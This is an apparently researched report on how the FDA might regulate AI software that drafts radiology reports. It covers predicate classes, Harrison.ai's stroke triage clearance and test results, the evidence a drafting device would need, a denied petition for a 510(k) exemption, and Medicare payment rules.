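In a 510(k), a company cites an existing device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, it must be as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

If the FDA has not authorized any drafting tool, the predicate has to come from one of the existing classes of image-reading software, none of which is a good match.

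| Existing class | What the software does | Why a draft report fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Notifies clinicians that a scan may be urgent | It may not direct attention to a place in the image, but a draft gives the location of each finding |
| Detection | Marks possible findings | A draft also interprets them, compares them with priors and describes normal structures |
| Diagnosis | Assesses a suspicious finding that the radiologist has picked out, for suspected cancer | A draft covers findings that nobody has picked out, and many other diseases |
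| Detection and diagnosis | Marks and assesses, for example, fractures or suspected cancers | Closest, but each product has a defined list of targets |

Statements of normal findings in a draft are a particular problem because a phrase like "No pneumothorax" means that a dangerous condition is absent. Triage products, by contrast, come with warnings that the lack of an alert does not rule anything out.

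A company could try to fit its product into an existing device class by limiting the text to a fixed list of findings and arguing that the sentences are just another way to display what a detection program found. Existing classes can hold fairly long lists. For example, the FDA has cleared a triage tool from a2z Radiology AI for seven abdominal conditions, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*. This argument would suit Harrison.ai's older template method better than a foundation model, which can write about things not on any list.

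A De Novo request doesn't need a predicate. The FDA creates a new class and writes "special controls", the tests and labeling that every device in the class must have. Review usually takes longer than for a 510(k). The agency's goal is 150 days instead of 90, not counting time the company spends answering questions.

Later companies can then use the first product as their predicate. In dentistry, for example, 3Shape cited an earlier De Novo from Dental Monitoring to obtain 510(k) clearance for software that analyzes scans of the mouth, according to Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026). If Cognita or Aidoc gets a De Novo first, Harrison.ai could file a 510(k), but it would have to meet special controls that the FDA wrote with a rival's chest X-ray product in mind. Those controls might not suit a device that reads CT.

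The FDA discussed generative AI publicly in November 2024, at the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. The agenda covered testing before sale, risk management, and monitoring after sale. The committee only gives advice, so the meeting did not create a class for drafting software or settle what evidence such software would need. For now, companies have to work from the rules for existing classes, guidance on computer-aided detection that the FDA last updated in 2022, and whatever the agency tells them privately.

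### Harrison.ai's stroke software as a precedent

Harrison.ai's second designated device to reach the market is triage software for acute infarct, brain tissue that has recently died because its blood supply failed. The software analyzes CT scans taken without contrast dye and moves suspected cases up the reading queue. The FDA received submission K253818 on 28 November 2025 and cleared it on 3 March 2026, 95 days later, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The clearance letter, which Innolitics' *Annalise Enterprise* (2026) reproduces, gives 12 February as the date of receipt, probably because the company sent revised material then.

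The predicate was Rapid NCCT Stroke, which flags blocked large arteries in the brain. In its public summary, available from the FDA, Harrison.ai describes a standalone test, which compares the software's output with expert judgments without a clinician using the tool. The scans came from five US hospital networks. At least two specialists judged each scan that had accompanying advanced imaging, and a third settled disagreements.

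The company tested 977 cases with thin CT slices and 1,050 with thicker ones. The two groups have the same average age and nearly the same mix of patients, so they may include many of the same people. About a third of the cases in each group probably had an infarct, judging by the margins of error.

Hospitals can choose among several settings. These are the most sensitive and most specific ones for thin slices, along with the predicate's published result:

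| Software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.ai, most sensitive setting | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Harrison.ai, most specific setting | 84.5% | 93.1% |
| Rapid NCCT Stroke | 63.5% | 95.1% |

Harrison.ai argues that its higher sensitivity makes its software less risky than the predicate. But the two products detect different findings and were tested on different patients, and the predicate raises fewer false alarms. The comparison was enough to show equivalence for triage, but it doesn't establish which product is better.

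The company also measured notification time, which averaged 81.6 seconds across 277 positive cases, compared with 2.5 minutes for the predicate. Harrison.ai estimates that the software could alert a clinician an hour or more earlier, based on published figures for how long scans wait. It did not measure whether any patient received treatment sooner, and the summary describes no reader study.

### What a drafting device would need to show

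A draft report can affect what a doctor sees in a scan and writes about it, whereas triage software affects when the doctor reads the scan. If 1,000 patients had brain CTs and 50 of them had an infarct, the stroke software at its most sensitive setting would flag about 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 151 of the other 950.

In triage, those 151 false alarms move some scans up the queue unnecessarily. If a drafting tool made the same errors, it would put a false stroke finding into 151 draft reports, and a radiologist would have to delete each one. The five missed infarcts would be worse, because triage software leaves those scans in their usual place in the queue, while a draft might state "No acute infarct".

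#### Indications

The indication for the stroke software defines a single finding in several paragraphs. It covers infarcts of at least 5 milliliters in patients aged 22 or older, excluding infarcts in the brainstem. A company that wants to draft reports on 100 findings could write 100 such definitions or persuade the FDA to accept broader ones.

It would also have to explain how the software handles findings outside the indication. If the FDA authorizes drafting for 14 findings, the company could block sentences about anything else, and the radiologist would have to dictate those. If the company allows them, the radiologist needs to know which sentences the FDA has not evaluated.

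#### Performance for each finding

To estimate a sensitivity of about 85% to within five percentage points, a company needs about 196 scans that contain the finding. If the finding appears in one of every 500 scans, the company would have to search about 98,000 scans to get them. A company could reduce the work by testing common and dangerous findings separately and grouping the rest, but a good average for a group can hide a rare finding that the software nearly always misses.

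False positives add up across findings. Harrison.ai's stroke software wrongly flags 15.9% of scans without an infarct at its most sensitive setting. A drafting tool with that error rate for each of 14 findings would average 2.2 false findings per normal report. To average one false finding per ten normal reports, it would need an average specificity of about 99.3%.

Because the drafts are free text, radiologists would also have to review a random sample of complete drafts for errors that counting findings can miss, such as findings reported on the wrong side, false comparisons and hallucinations, including statements about findings that were not on the test list.

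#### A reader study

The company would probably need a reader study showing that radiologists' signed reports are at least as accurate with the drafts as without them. A standalone test of the AI would not measure how often its misses lead radiologists to miss the same findings, as seemed to happen in Chen's mammography study.

Harrison.ai's pilot study could help the company plan a later study, but the 49% saving in reporting time would not be enough on its own. If the company wants to claim only that drafts save time without reducing accuracy, it has to agree with the FDA on how large a drop in accuracy the later study must rule out. A margin of five percentage points, for example, could allow radiologists to miss five more of every 100 collapsed lungs.

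#### Subgroups

The FDA's special controls for triage software require enough cases from important patient groups and equipment types to estimate performance for each. This is hard even for one finding. In the thin-slice stroke test, 12.1% of the 977 cases came from patients recorded as a race other than white. If a third of them, about 39 people, had an infarct, the margin of error for sensitivity in that group would be about ten percentage points either way.

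Test results for a drafting tool need to be broken down further, for example by whether patients had a prior scan. If drafts are accurate for patients with a prior scan but poor for those without one, the overall figure will depend on how many of each were in the test.

#### Labeling

The label for triage software has to describe the intended users and patients, compatible scanners, test results and situations where the software may fail. A useful label for drafting software would also list the findings the FDA evaluated and state whether the software reads prior images or only prior reports. It should give separate error rates for omissions and false findings, because radiologists check for them in different ways.

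#### Changes to the model

A company normally needs a new 510(k) for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But if the FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan, the company can make the changes described in it without a new 510(k) for each one. The plan also describes how the company will test the changes and what effects it expects.

K253818 has no such plan. A drafting product would have more use for one, since Harrison.ai released two versions of its foundation model between June and November 2026. Replacing the whole model could change thousands of kinds of sentences at once, so a plan might more easily cover retraining the same model on new data, with a fixed set of tests that each update must pass. The company could not add a new intended use through such a plan.

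### Drafting tools already on sale

Some companies already sell software that writes parts of radiology reports. Whether they need FDA authorization depends largely on what the software analyzes.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some medical software from the legal definition of a device. One exclusion covers certain software that supports a professional's decision and lets the professional review the basis for its advice. It does not apply to software that analyzes a medical image. Another covers software that transfers or displays medical results without interpreting them. Applying these rules to particular products gives only probable answers:

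| Software | Source of the text | Probable legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Rad AI Impressions | Findings the radiologist dictated | Probably not a device if it only summarizes them |
| HOPPR Presto | Results from AI models that the practice chooses | Depends on whether Presto only transfers the results or also interprets them |
| DeepHealth Reporting Pro | Dictation, AI findings and measurements | Different functions may have different answers |
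| Northwestern's model | Images | Built for the hospital system's own use |
| Harrison.Rad 2 | Images | Released only for research |

HOPPR has sold Presto since June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News. The image models that feed Presto may themselves be medical devices, so a practice should check the authorization for each one. An authorized triage model may not be suitable, because it may be authorized only to send alerts, not to supply sentences for a report.

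DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the imaging-center company RadNet, launched its product the same month. It combines speech recognition with AI-generated findings and impressions, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026). The case for exclusion is good when an impression is based only on dictated findings, but not when it is based on the software's own reading of the scan.

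It is less clear whether hospitals that build their own tools must file a 510(k). The requirement applies to companies that must register with the FDA and plan to distribute a device commercially. Licensed practitioners who make devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register. Northwestern could argue that this exemption covers software its own radiologists use, but it is debatable whether a 12-hospital system counts as a practitioner's practice. Harrison.ai could not use this argument to sell its software to hospitals.

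### The petition to skip some FDA reviews

Harrison.ai also asked the FDA on 22 October 2025 to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review. The consulting firm Rubrum Advising filed the petition for the company, and the FDA published it for comment that December in *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025).

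The exemption would have applied to the four classes of triage, detection and diagnosis software. A manufacturer with at least one clearance for such a product could have launched others without a new 510(k), although it would have needed an earlier triage clearance to launch new triage software. In return, the manufacturer would have had to monitor performance after sale and supply the software only to sites that trained their users. The petition did not cover drafting software itself, but the exemption could have let Harrison.ai add detection programs that feed into drafts.

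#### Harrison.ai's case

Harrison.ai argues that US patients are missing out on tools that doctors elsewhere already use. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company says AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. Its chest X-ray software checks for more than 100 findings in other countries, while its nine US clearances cover 13 findings across chest X-rays and brain CTs. At that rate, clearing every finding separately would take many more submissions.

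Harrison.ai also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033. This is almost certainly too high, though there may still be a serious shortage. The American College of Radiology represents about 40,000 physicians in total, and the 42,000 figure closely matches a 2020 projection by the Association of American Medical Colleges for a group of specialties that includes radiology.

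#### The radiologists' response

The American College of Radiology (2026) neither endorsed nor flatly opposed the petition. It listed changes it would want if the FDA granted the exemption, including public summaries of each product and mandatory participation in a national registry that tracks performance. It also wanted the earlier clearance to be for a similar product, so that experience with a two-dimensional chest X-ray tool, for example, would not qualify a company to skip review of a chest CT tool.

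The college said clearance of a narrow, conventional program should not exempt a product powered by a general-purpose foundation model from review unless the new product did a similar narrow task. This restriction would have kept Harrison.ai from using its stroke clearance to avoid review of drafting software.

The college was closer to the company's position on one point, suggesting that the FDA could rely more on standalone tests and less on reader studies if only qualified image readers use a product. This may be reasonable for a program that marks one kind of finding, but the evidence on automation bias makes it a poor argument when the software drafts full reports.

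RSNA (2026) opposed the exemption outright. It argued that AI failures can go unnoticed because a missed finding does not look like a malfunction, and that success with one product does not guarantee success with the next. It wanted the FDA to require change control plans and let radiologists report problems directly to the agency.

#### The denial

The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. Most of the more than 45 comments opposed it, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency concluded that it could not legally grant the exemption and that doing so would not be in the public interest, according to Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026).

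The petition claimed that radiologists can readily detect changes that make such software less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because the correct diagnosis may still be unknown when the software gives its answer. For example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell whether a suspicious mark on a screening mammogram is cancer. The same problem arises when software drafts a sentence about a doubtful lung nodule, which a later CT scan might confirm or disprove.

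The FDA looked back at several years of 510(k) submissions in one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis and found that it had put every one on hold, at least partly because of problems with performance testing. Many of the manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA takes this to show that one clearance does not prove a company can test its next product properly, while Harrison.ai says it suggests that the FDA's expectations need another look.

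The holds fit either explanation. According to Carey, the FDA eventually cleared these submissions, so the companies were able to resolve the problems, but it would help to know how. The reviews protected patients if the companies had to fix software that performed badly, while Harrison.ai has a stronger case if they mostly reformatted results or dropped findings that were too expensive to test. Harrison.ai says the FDA does not systematically track how often manufacturers narrow a product in response to its feedback, and collecting those figures would be useful.

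Harrison.ai now wants the FDA to accept standalone tests in place of reader studies, give more weight to data from other countries, and count efficiency as a clinical benefit. The last two changes could help its drafting software, because the company has many users abroad and a faster report is valuable if it is just as accurate. But the efficiency claim would still need a reader study.

### Who would pay for it?

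FDA authorization would not require Medicare or any other insurer to pay extra for the software.

#### The inpatient add-on

Medicare generally pays a hospital a fixed amount for an inpatient stay, based on the patient's diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that uses an expensive new product can therefore lose money. The new technology add-on payment covers part of the extra cost for a limited time. The usual formula is:

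$$\text{Add-on}=0.65\times\min(T,\;C-P)$$

Medicare pays the hospital an add-on only if the whole stay costs more than Medicare's standard payment. The add-on is 65% of that excess or 65% of the technology's cost, whichever is less. For example, if the software costs $200 for one patient and the stay costs $150 more than the standard payment, the add-on is 65% of $150, or $97.50.

An applicant normally has to show that its product is new and a substantial clinical improvement over existing options. Since fiscal year 2021, devices with a Breakthrough designation have had an easier route, in which Medicare treats them as new and waives the clinical improvement test. The FDA must have authorized the device for the designated indication, and the company still has to show that patients who use it have unusually high costs. Medicare revises its payment rules every year, so a drafting tool authorized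 in 2027 or later would be subject to the rules in effect when its maker applies.

Harrison.ai's software for obstructive hydrocephalus became eligible for the add-on. The company says in *Harrison.ai Redefines CT Imaging AI with Three FDA Breakthrough Designations* that the software was one of only two designated radiology devices ever to become eligible. The condition, a blockage of fluid in the brain, often leads to surgery and intensive care, so high costs are easy to show.

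The add-on usually lasts two to three years after a product reaches the market. The FDA cleared the hydrocephalus software in August 2023. If Medicare counts from that date, the add-on has probably ended, because three years had passed before Medicare's new fiscal year began on 1 October 2026. If the software went on sale later, the payments may have continued for another year.

Drafting software would have more trouble qualifying because a hospital might use it for nearly every inpatient who has an X-ray, and those patients as a group do not have unusually high costs. A designation limited to a few life-threatening findings might narrow the group, but the company would then have to separate the cost of drafting those reports from the cost of drafting the others.

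#### Outpatient scans

The add-on does not apply to outpatients, whose scans account for the long waits that Tran cites. Medicare makes a temporary extra payment for some new devices in hospital outpatient care, but that payment is meant for products that touch the patient, such as implants, so drafting software would not qualify.

Medicare also pays the radiologist a fee for interpreting each scan. That fee includes writing the report and stays the same if software writes the first draft. A separate fee would require a billing code for the software's work. The American College of Radiology notes that a permanent code requires widespread use, published clinical evidence and, where the law calls for it, FDA clearance. Even with a code, Medicare might decide that drafting is part of a service it already pays for.

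The college also says there is no dedicated payment for checking and monitoring AI. A practice that audits unedited drafts therefore has to cover the cost itself, which is easier for a large hospital group than for a small practice.

For most buyers, the software would have to pay for itself by saving time. Suppose a radiologist's time costs $300 an hour. The 29.4 seconds that Northwestern's drafts saved per X-ray would be worth $2.45. If Harrison.ai's drafts cut 49% from Northwestern's original 189.2 seconds, the saving would be worth $7.73. That saving would have to cover the software, its installation and the audits. The practice would benefit only if the radiologist used the time to read more scans or the practice paid for fewer hours.

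Radiologists may also stop using a tool that the FDA has authorized. Many detection and triage products failed in practice because they produced too many alerts to check, according to the news article reposted by the Connecticut Hospital Association. In the same article, Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, says that a tool that drafts only simple cases, or that radiologists do not trust, brings none of the benefits.
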